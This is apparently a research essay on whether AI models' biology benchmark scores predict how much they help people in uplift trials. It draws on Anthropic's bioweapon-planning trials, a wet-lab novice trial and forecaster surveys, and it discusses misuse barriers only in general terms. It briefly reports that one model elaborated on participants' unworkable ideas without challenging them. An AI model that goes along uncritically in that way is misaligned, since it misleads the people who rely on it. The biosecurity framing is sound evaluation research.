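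With 20 models, four at each of the five scores and with the same scatter, the interval for the sixth model would narrow to about 7 to 17 points. A score below about 29% would then rule out an uplift of 10 points, so the test could be used to clear weaker models. It still couldn't show whether the uplift from the model that scored 55% reaches 10 points.

Researchers can check a line like this by leaving out one model, fitting the line to the others and predicting the missing result. The bladder cancer researchers did this with their trials, and every omitted trial fell within its 95% interval. But the check is easy to pass when there are few models. The line fitted to every model except E predicts an uplift of 15 points for a score of 60%, with an interval from about −1 to 31. E's actual result of 12 falls inside that interval, but so would almost any plausible result. A fair check also includes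 assessing whether the interval is narrow enough to act on.

### Noise in both measurements

The example overstates how precisely trials measure uplift. In the Active Site trial, the 13.5-point difference in success at growing cells has a standard error of about 8 points, more than three times the typical miss in the example. At success rates around 60%, reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 1,200 people in each arm.

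Scores are noisy too. A test with 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points because a different 100 questions would have given a somewhat different result. The effect of both kinds of noise on a correlation is called attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_u}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between score and uplift across models. The reliability $\rho_x$ is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between models, and $\rho_u$ is the same share for measured uplift.

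If the true scores and uplifts have variances of about 200 and 16, as in the example, an error variance of 25 in the scores gives $\rho_x=200/225\approx 0.89$. An error variance of 64 (8 points squared) in the uplifts gives $\rho_u=16/80=0.2$. Even if true score predicted true uplift perfectly, the expected correlation between the measured values would be only about 0.42 ($R^2$ of 0.18). A developer could therefore reject an excellent test because the trials were too small to show how good it was.

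Noise in uplift scatters the points but doesn't tilt the line on average, whereas noise in the scores flattens it, multiplying the slope by $\rho_x$. The flattened slope is still right for predicting a new model's uplift if its score is equally noisy, but not if the developer measures the new model differently, for example with much more effort on elicitation. Refusals are an obvious case, since they explain most of the gap in scores between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6. The model needs the same settings in the test as participants get in the trial.

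Having only a few models can also make $R^2$ too high. If a test is unrelated to uplift, five models will still give an $R^2$ of 0.25 on average. The simulations in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* show errors in both directions. The true trial-level value was 0.90, but the median estimate was 0.93 with five trials of 60 patients and 0.78 with thirty trials of the same size. An $R^2$ from a handful of small trials is therefore weak evidence, whether it is high or low. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* reports that measurement error affects the threshold effect less than it affects $R^2$.

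### Ceilings

Suppose three models all score 97% on a test, and trials find uplifts of 12, 20 and 31 points. The test is saturated, so the next model to score 97% could plausibly produce an uplift anywhere in that range. A line fitted to weaker models would probably underestimate the uplift from the best ones, whose scores have stopped rising.

Uplift has limits as well. If 55% of the control arm succeed at a task, no model can raise the success rate by more than 45 percentage points. If a task is so hard that almost nobody finishes it in the time allowed, even models that helped people get much further will seem to give no uplift. The relationship between score and uplift is therefore likely to be flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Researchers can fit a curve of that shape, but they need data from more models than they would to fit a line.

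### Release dates and new kinds of model

Newer models tend to score higher on almost every test. They also tend to have better interfaces and to write more clearly, and their users have had more practice with AI. If uplift rises over time for any of these reasons, every test with rising scores will seem to predict it.

If models A to E in the invented example had come out at six-month intervals, release date would predict uplift exactly as well as the score does, with the same $R^2$ of 0.82. To show that the score adds information beyond release date, researchers need models whose scores don't simply rise with release date, such as a small recent model with a low score or two models from the same month with very different scores. Researchers would learn more from these comparisons than from adding another frontier model that follows the trend.

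Safeguards can hide a real relationship between test scores and uplift. Buyse and colleagues describe how doctors who see a poor surrogate result often switch the patient to more aggressive treatment, which can weaken the link between the surrogate and survival. Developers similarly put stronger safeguards on models with high scores. If a trial used models as released, the most capable ones might give the least help, and the slope of uplift against score could even be negative. To learn what a score means for capability, researchers should therefore switch the safeguards off, as in the Active Site trial.

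The last problem is extrapolation, because a developer usually wants a prediction for a model more capable than any that has been through a trial. For a model that scores 85%, the line in the example predicts an uplift of 19.7 points, with an interval from about 7 to 32. Even this wide interval assumes that the line stays straight beyond 60%, which data from weaker models can't confirm. A new ability, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment failed, could make people much more successful without changing the model's score on a written test very much.

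Medicine has this problem with new types of drug. Buyse and colleagues wrote in 2000 that applying an old relationship to a new treatment requires a "leap of faith" that must rest mainly on biology. A relationship can also weaken as circumstances change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease got worse was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.98 across 10 trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. The 2022 review links the decline to better treatments that had become available for patients whose disease had progressed.

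### Models and tasks

Validation across models keeps the task and the type of participant fixed and changes the model. Validation across tasks keeps the model fixed and tests whether people gain more on the tasks where the model scores higher. The two are easy to confuse because a single trial of one model on many tasks can produce an impressive scatter plot of uplift against test score.

Suppose a model scores 90% on planning tasks and 30% on troubleshooting, and novices who use it gain 20 points on planning and 3 on troubleshooting. Across tasks, higher scores go with greater uplift. Then a new model scores 60% on troubleshooting. The trial doesn't show whether novices would gain more from it than from the old one. Uplift on troubleshooting may have been small because the model was bad at it, or because novices couldn't describe what had gone wrong or couldn't physically carry out the advice.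 In the last two cases, a better model might add little uplift.

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs evidence that test scores predict uplift across models. Evidence that they predict uplift across tasks matters when deciding whether a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one. Every trial of this kind uses a substitute task because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon.

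### Predicting uplift from several scores

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make a proposal for both decisions. They are researchers at MIT, and their paper argues that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety. To keep up with new models, they suggest predicting uplift from several benchmark scores at once:

$$U\sim\beta_1\,BM_1+\beta_2\,BM_2+\dots+\beta_n\,BM_n$$

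Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula that predicts the uplift ratio, $U$, from a model's scores on $n$ benchmarks, $BM_1$ to $BM_n$. Each coefficient $\beta$ is the change in predicted uplift for a given change in one score. For biology, they suggest combining graduate-level exams with a measure of how reliably a model follows instructions. Developers would use the formula for minor updates and reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues don't fit the formula to any data, so its coefficients don't have values yet.

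Using several scores makes sense, because helping a novice probably takes more than knowledge of biology. But each added benchmark requires more trials. With an intercept and four benchmarks, a formula can fit the results for five models perfectly even if all the scores are irrelevant. Since scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, it would also be hard to tell which benchmarks mattered. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, but their formula includes no check against release date or overall capability. They also don't give a prediction interval or a minimum number of models, though they want forecasting tools to quantify uncertainty.

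Measuring uplift as a ratio also causes problems. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, $U$ is infinite, and the regression can't use an infinite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite $U$ as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. But a control arm of 100 people with a true success rate of 2% has a 13% chance of producing no successes, and the warning would then be false. Ratios also vary from trial to trial. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of published trials lists two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, with the task described in the same words each time. The ratio is 2.1 in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card and 1.5 in the Claude Opus 4 system card.

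Other parts of the proposal would help with calibration. It calls for every trial to report how people do alone, how the model does alone and how people do with the model, all on the same tasks. That would give each model a score closely comparable to the trial's outcome. It also calls for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be worrying.

### An index for stand-in tasks

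For choosing substitute tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues propose to measure how similar two tasks are. They describe each task with 18 numbers: four for the thinking it requires, six for the fields of knowledge, four for resources and four for risk, such as how easily someone could detect the activity. To compare two tasks, they multiply the tasks' numbers feature by feature, weight the products and add them up. Dividing by each task's own weighted total gives the index:

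$$S=\frac{\sum_{k} w_k\,p_k\,q_k}{\left|\sum_{k} w_k\,p_k\right|\,\left|\sum_{k} w_k\,q_k\right|}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the two tasks' numbers for feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that feature. A second formula turns similarity into the probability that the harmless task is a valid stand-in:

$$P(\text{valid}\mid S)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_0-\beta_1 S}}$$

In the worked example, the harmless task is designing a protocol to make a benign protein, and the task of concern is planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. The example gives a similarity of 0.78 and, with $\beta_0=0.75$ and $\beta_1=1.59$, a probability of 0.88.

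Vaccaro and colleagues say that these coefficients are assumed for illustration and that the framework still needs testing, so none of the numbers should guide a real decision. With these coefficients, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being a valid pair, and two with a similarity of 1 would have only a 91% chance.

The 0.78 can't be reproduced, because the paper doesn't give the weights behind it. With the index as printed, doubling every weight halves the result, and a task compared with itself doesn't generally score 1. A standard cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers, doesn't have these problems. With equal weights, it would give the two example tasks 0.90.

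The threshold for validity is low. In the main text, a stand-in task must predict results on similar tasks with an $R^2$ above 0.25 on new data, but in the appendix, it needs only a correlation of at least 0.25, which is an $R^2$ of about 0.06. An $R^2$ of 0.25 makes a prediction interval about 13% narrower than it would be without the stand-in task, and an $R^2$ of 0.06 makes it about 3% narrower. By comparison, the eye measurement that Buyse and colleagues rejected had a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.69.

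The appendix also doesn't specify what the correlation is calculated over. It describes one correlation across many pairs of tasks, but then gives the probability that a single pair reaches the minimum. To calculate a correlation for a single pair, researchers would need the uplift from several models on both tasks, so the shortage of models would again be a problem.

Researchers would also need to measure uplift on the dangerous task, which the stand-in was meant to make unnecessary. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating on safe tasks first, and extending the results to dangerous ones only after a stand-in has predicted uplift on similar safe tasks. That would provide evidence for the stand-in, which is much better than choosing one because it looks right. But the safe tasks may all share something that the dangerous one lacks. For example, volunteers in a study can order materials openly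 and ask a colleague for advice, whereas an attacker has to hide what they are doing and why.

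## Do higher-scoring models give people more uplift?

Answering this question requires trials in which comparable people do the same task with different models, and very few exist. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could use the leading models of three companies at once, so the trial estimates the models' combined uplift and can't compare them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven leading developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

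The policy research institute RAND ran an earlier exercise in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using one of two models. Vaccaro and colleagues put the exercise's uplift ratio at 0.94 and list the result as not significant. RAND didn't name the two models, so nobody can look up their test scores. That leaves the trials in Anthropic's system cards.

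### Plans for reconstructing a virus

In Anthropic's longest series of trials, biologists with PhDs write a plan for reconstructing a virus that is hard to work with, but do no lab work. Graders mark the plans using a scheme by the consultancy Deloitte that includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Some participants have a Claude model without its safeguards, while the control group has only the internet.

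Anthropic reported uplift ratios for three models in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card. It then tested Opus 4.6 on the same task and later added Claude Mythos Preview. The table lists the results alongside scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and SecureBio's creative biology test, which covers unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test (%) | Creative biology test (%) | Uplift ratio | Average critical failures |
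|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | – | 41 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Opus 4 | – | 45 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 47.7 | 52.4 | 1.97 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 48.3 | 60.3 | – | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.4 | – | – | 4.3 |

The creative biology test ranks the first three models in the same order as the uplift ratios do. But the Opus 4.5 participants had four days and the Opus 4 participants had two, so Anthropic compared each group with its own control group. Dividing the plan scores by the ratios gives control scores of about 34% in the Opus 4.5 trial and 27% in the Opus 4 trial. People evidently write better plans when they have more time, with or without a model.

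Uplift can appear to be levelling off or climbing fast, depending on whether it is measured as the ratio or the difference between the model group and the control group. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference rose by nearly half, from about 22 points to 33.

Small errors in the control group's score matter too. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 would have reached 2 if the control group had scored half a percentage point lower.

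Opus 4.6 doesn't fit this order. It scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.5 on creative biology and about the same on the virology test, but people who used it wrote worse plans, averaging 52% compared with 61% for Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic. The gap could easily be due to chance or to the Opus 4.6 group having three days instead of four. Each group had ten people, and if their scores varied about as much as in Anthropic's other planning trial, 9 points is about one and a half standard errors.

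Anthropic revised the Opus 4.5 group's score down to 61% from the 66.8% reported in its earlier card. If the control score hadn't also changed, this revision would have lowered the ratio from 1.97 to 1.80, just below Opus 4's.

Mythos Preview fits the expected pattern better. It scored 9 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the virology test, and its users' plans averaged 4.3 critical failures instead of 6.6. Both groups had three days, and Anthropic graded them alongside the same control group of just six people. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five plans by itself, which averaged 4.0 critical failures. Researchers would need this model-alone score for several models to find out whether it predicts uplift.

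All these comparisons share a circular assumption. The trials take so long that participants use an earlier version of each model than the one Anthropic releases. Anthropic concluded from automated tests that the earlier version of Opus 4.5 performed as well as the final one. That conclusion applies to uplift only if automated tests track uplift, which is what the comparisons are meant to check.

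### Other tasks for trained biologists

Anthropic also compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on a task closer to the creative biology test. Molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as the control group, with no significant difference between the two models. On the automated test, Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% and Opus 4.5 scored 52.4%, an increase Anthropic called substantial.

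The improvement may still have helped people. The trial split 20 biologists between a model group and a control group, and groups of about ten can reveal only large differences between models. A developer can say that the automated score rose and that nobody has detected a matching rise in uplift.

Mythos Preview had a similar result on a third task, in which ten biologists planned catastrophic scenarios. According to Anthropic, the graders considered the results consistent with those of earlier models, despite Mythos Preview's higher score on the virology test. They noticed that the model often elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. A question set wouldn't reveal this weakness, because its authors choose the problems and every question has a right answer.

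### Plans for acquiring a biological weapon

The other series with several models is the weapons-acquisition trial for which Anthropic set its fivefold risk threshold. In the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes groups of eight to ten people with up to two days to write a plan. Against the control group's 25%, the Sonnet 4 group averaged 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Sonnet 3.7 had been through the trial in an earlier round. The automated tests do not all rank the three models the same way:

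| | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long-form virology tasks | lowest | middle | highest |
| Virology Capabilities Test | middle | lowest | highest |
| Creative biology test | 41% | 37% | 45% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

The comparison of Sonnet 4 with Opus 4 is the most informative in any of these trials. Anthropic released the two models together, so release date can't explain why one helped people more. They also share a control group, so an unusually strong or weak control group can't change their order. Opus 4 did better on every test in the table except the weapons questions, and its users scored 21 points higher than Sonnet 4's users.

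The 21-point gap is probably not due to chance, but that depends on what Anthropic means by its error figures of ±13 points for the Opus 4 group and ±11 for the Sonnet 4 group. If these are standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores varied, the gap is nearly four standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. If they are standard errors of the averages, the gap is only slightly larger than one standard error. The first reading is much more plausible, because the second would require individual scores to vary almost as widely as a 0–100% scale allows.

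On the first reading, Sonnet 4's gain over the control group would also be statistically significant, although Vaccaro and colleagues list only Opus 4's as significant in that trial. The trial may exaggerate the gap between the two models, because the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model.

Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 are harder to rank. Sonnet 4 was ahead in the trial and on the long-form tasks, in which a model works through a multi-step virology problem, but Sonnet 3.7 scored higher on the virology and creative biology tests. Three models are too few to show that long-form tasks predict uplift and question sets don't. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a test unrelated to uplift has a one in six chance of matching the trial's order. With five such independent tests, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will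 match.

### Why Sonnet 3.7 has two ratios

The original ratio for Sonnet 3.7, about 2.1, came from two small trials in which Anthropic gave people 12 hours over two days to write their plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, a ratio of 2.08. Anthropic staff averaged 27% without it and 57% with it, a ratio of 2.11.

The close match is probably partly luck. With about ten people in each group and individual differences as large as those Anthropic reports, each ratio would have a standard error of about 0.4. The groups also didn't all use the same model. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* says the outside participants used two preview versions of Sonnet 3.7, one of which was less likely to refuse harmful requests.

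In its next system card, Anthropic reported that the ratio from the earlier round was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated marking scheme. The wording suggests that Deloitte regraded the old plans instead of running a new trial. If so, the ratio fell from 2.1 to 1.5 because the marking rules changed, not because of new participants or a different time limit.

That change is more than three times the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 in the later card, which is a reason to be cautious about all the other ratios. Someone who compared Sonnet 3.7's original 2.1 with Sonnet 4's 1.70 would have concluded that the newer model helped people less.

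The marking scheme may also have affected how Opus 4 compared with Anthropic's risk thresholds. Besides the threshold of 5, Anthropic had a lower one of 2.8, and it considered the risk acceptable up to that level. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic said it couldn't rule the risk out. Under the old scheme, the ratio would have been about 3.5, above the lower threshold, if it had risen in the same proportion as Sonnet 3.7's. Nobody can tell whether it would have risen that much, but thresholds on a ratio mean little unless the marking scheme stays fixed.

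### What three points allow

We can still fit a line to the three virus-task ratios against the creative biology scores. On the fitted line, the ratio rises by about 0.05 for each extra point on the test, and the $R^2$ is 0.79. For Opus 4.6, which scored 60.3%, the line predicts a ratio of 2.4.

The trouble is the uncertainty. With three models, and so one degree of freedom, the multiplier is 12.7. The typical miss is 0.22, and the 95% prediction interval is

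$$2.4\pm 12.7\times 0.22\times 2.08\approx 2.4\pm 5.8$$

The last factor, 2.08, is large because Opus 4.6 scored well above the models used to fit the line. The interval runs from below zero, which is impossible for a ratio, to about 8. Even for a model that scored in the middle of the fitted range, the interval would be 1.7 ± 3.2. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that no plausible trial result could have shown the line to be wrong.

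These calculations also treat the three ratios as exact measurements from identical trials. Fitting the ratios from the acquisition trials to the same test instead gives an even wider interval, and pooling the two tasks would mix up the effect of the model with the effect of the task.

Testing ten models would shrink the interval in the middle of the range from ±3.2 to about ±0.5, assuming the same scatter. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's reasoning about chemical and biological risk, encourages the company to scale up its evaluations with people. The need for these evaluations is growing as models approach the thresholds. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 didn't cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

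### A study of 19 models

Trials of political persuasion are cheap enough to run on a large scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them. The researchers compared their change in opinion with that of a control group who had no such conversation.

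Hackenburg and colleagues found that models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. They gave many of the open models the same conversational training to separate the effect of size from the effect of companies' different training methods. They had enough models and participants to tell that the slope was positive, which isn't possible with Anthropic's three ratios.

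Training method mattered more than scale. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing the instructions in its prompt increased it by up to 27%. A small open model with this training could be about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o released months apart differed by about 3.5 points, more than the average gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Predictions based on scale alone would therefore get the general trend right but could still be badly wrong about a particular model.

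The study also gives a reason to be cautious about using knowledge tests to predict a model's effect on people. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 factual claims the models made and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If a company retrained a model with these methods, the model's score on a test of factual accuracy could fall while its effect on people grew.

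Online recruitment made the study possible. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, and participants needed only a browser and no special expertise. The outcome was a rating on a scale, available as soon as the conversation ended. Anthropic's virus task took each participant up to 16 hours and required a PhD in biology, and expert graders then had to read the plans. If spread evenly across the 19 models, the study's 76,977 participants would come to about 4,000 per model, compared with ten or twelve in each of Anthropic's recent groups.

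However, persuading someone is different from helping them. In the persuasion study, the model can steer the conversation and its words produce the outcome directly, so the participant doesn't need a goal or any relevant skill. Someone planning a biological procedure has to ask useful questions, recognise bad answers and turn the good ones into a plan. If they get any of these steps wrong, a better model may not help. An uplift trial of persuasion would have to randomly assign persuaders, such as campaigners, to work with or without a model.

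The link between a model's capability and its effect should therefore be easier to find in persuasion than in biology. Even in persuasion, with 19 models, the link was weak enough that training outweighed large differences in scale. This is a reason to expect wide prediction intervals for biological uplift too, although a good biology test might predict uplift better than computing power predicted persuasion.

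### How far the ordering goes

Test scores and human results agree best when the models' scores are far apart. Opus 4 clearly outscored Sonnet 4 and helped people more. Mythos Preview outscored Opus 4.6 on virology, and its users had fewer critical failures. Scores and human results also agreed for two similar models. Anthropic found that Sonnet 3.7 and its predecessor, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, performed comparably both on the virology test and in the acquisition trial.

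When models are closer together, their order depends on the test or the marking scheme, as with Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, or disappears, as with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer whose new model scores far above the last one can reasonably expect it to help people write better plans. But no published data show how to convert the 9 points that Mythos Preview gained on the virology test into a ratio or a number of percentage points of uplift. Even the ordering is based on written plans that nobody carried out in a laboratory.

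## Why did high biology scores not translate into success in the laboratory?

In the Active Site trial, people had to do the laboratory work, not just plan it. The 77 participants in the AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Only four of them (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people (6.6%) who had the internet but no models.

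### Results in the laboratory

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Its five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

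Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The table combines the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

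| Task | Assumed: internet only / with models (%) | Actual: internet only / with models (%) | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | – | 78 / 82 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 / 58 | 55 / 69 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5 / 85.5 | 18 / 16 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 42 / 63 | 12 / 18 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | – | 7 / 10 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
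| All three core tasks | 18.8 / 40.4 | 6.6 / 5.2 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, so these results are all consistent with the models making no difference. The best evidence that they helped comes from growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and made a median of three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the main one because it excludes people after random assignment, although the two groups lost almost the same number.

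Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. This is less conclusive than it sounds because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. In a separate analysis that counted only the furthest step each person reached, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

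Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, so that the results on each task informed the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated uplift ratio was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing the core tasks, it was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because the estimate also drew on tasks where the AI group did better. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome, but it suggests that the models probably increased the chance of success a little and probably didn't triple it.

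The same generation of models had a much larger effect on written tests. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices models to use on eight biology tests, the novices' accuracy improved by an odds ratio of 4.16, which corresponds to an uplift ratio of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test alone, the uplift ratio was more than 5. Both uplift ratios are above the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task.

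### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

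| | Internet only (%) | With models (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30 | 40 | 10 | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2.00 |
| All forecasters | 12 | 27 | 15 | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The differences and ratios here compare medians, so they only roughly describe what any individual expected.

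These forecasts are the closest available record of how informed people converted high test scores into expected uplift. The median forecaster thought models would more than double novices' success. The trial contradicts this forecast if uplift is measured as a difference in success rates, but not if it is measured as a ratio. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes the predicted gain of 15 points. The interval for the ratio goes up to 2.62, so the predicted ratio of 2.25 remains possible.

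Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest away. Yet the virologists' median forecasts imply a ratio of 1.33, almost the same as the pooled estimate for the core tasks. Their largest error was expecting 30% of novices in the control arm to succeed with only the internet. The comparison is noisy because it includes only 17 virologists, but it shows that someone can estimate fairly well how much a model multiplies success while badly misjudging how many people will succeed.

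Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. In a group of 77, that would be about five people in 2026 and eight or nine in 2030. The drop from 27% to 7% is large for a trial in which nine people succeeded altogether, and the forecasters may have overcorrected.

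The respondents changed their views on outbreaks much less. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double their initial estimate.

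Experts in an earlier survey had reacted more strongly to hypothetical capabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The surveys asked different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, people seem to have inferred a lot from what models could do on their own. Models may already meet the condition about the test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on a par with teams of top virologists.

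### Hands-on skill

The most obvious explanation for the gap is that written tests barely measure hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge, such as keeping a sample sterile or recognizing unhealthy cells by eye. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure is more useful than reading about it. If a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle, repeating the trial with better models should produce little improvement, at least while the models help mostly through text.

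However, the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation very well. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and judging by eye, yet more than half of the control arm succeeded, and the evidence that models helped is strongest for this task. The AI group did worse than the control arm only on assembling DNA, which starts with the desk work of choosing the right pieces and materials. The researchers had expected models to raise success on this task by 27 points and had picked the models partly for their scores on a test of such desk work.

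Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse. They write for SecureBio, drawing on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience, and say the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. The results for growing cells partly support them. But some barrier remained, because more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

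### Wrong advice

Part of the problem was that the models gave bad advice. In the DNA assembly transcripts, Hong and colleagues found that models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice.

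A model can outscore experts and still often be wrong, which makes the gap between test scores and laboratory results less surprising. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 beat nearly all the virologists but got more than half of the questions wrong. A virologist might notice a bad answer and ask again, whereas a novice may only find out after days of failed work.

If wrong advice was the main obstacle, better models could help a great deal, and the gains should be especially clear in DNA assembly. The gains might also be sudden. Suppose a procedure requires five correct choices and a model gets each right 60% of the time, independently. It would get all five right about 8% of the time. If it got each choice right 90% of the time, it would get all five right about 59% of the time.

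An automated test could also detect wrong advice if its questions resembled the ones that novices ask. If wrong advice explains the poor laboratory results, the existing tests used the wrong questions, but testing a model without a human could still work. A lack of hands-on skill would be a harder problem for test designers.

### How participants used the models

Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. About 40% apparently never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. The true share may be lower, because the researchers couldn't export files from Claude and so counted only uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text.

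The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had an easier job in one respect, because experts had already written the questions. In the laboratory, participants had to notice a problem and describe it themselves. This is one of several reasons why people can do worse than the model they are using.

If the main obstacle was that participants used the models poorly, people who had practised with the same models on laboratory problems would get more uplift. The four-hour course before the trial covered prompting, document reading and image tools, but used generic examples. A newer model might also help more if it needed less skilful prompting, for instance because it requested photographs that users had not thought to send.

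There is little evidence that using the models more would have helped. For growing cells, each standard deviation of extra use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploading images, the figure was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Neither result is statistically significant. The results also don't rule out a benefit, because people whose experiments were failing may have asked more questions.

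Between week 2 and week 8 of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped them. Poor prompting could explain the AI group's disappointment, but wrong advice from the models would explain it at least as well.

### Whether the trial was too small

Hong and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. The tasks were much harder than their pilot work had suggested, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

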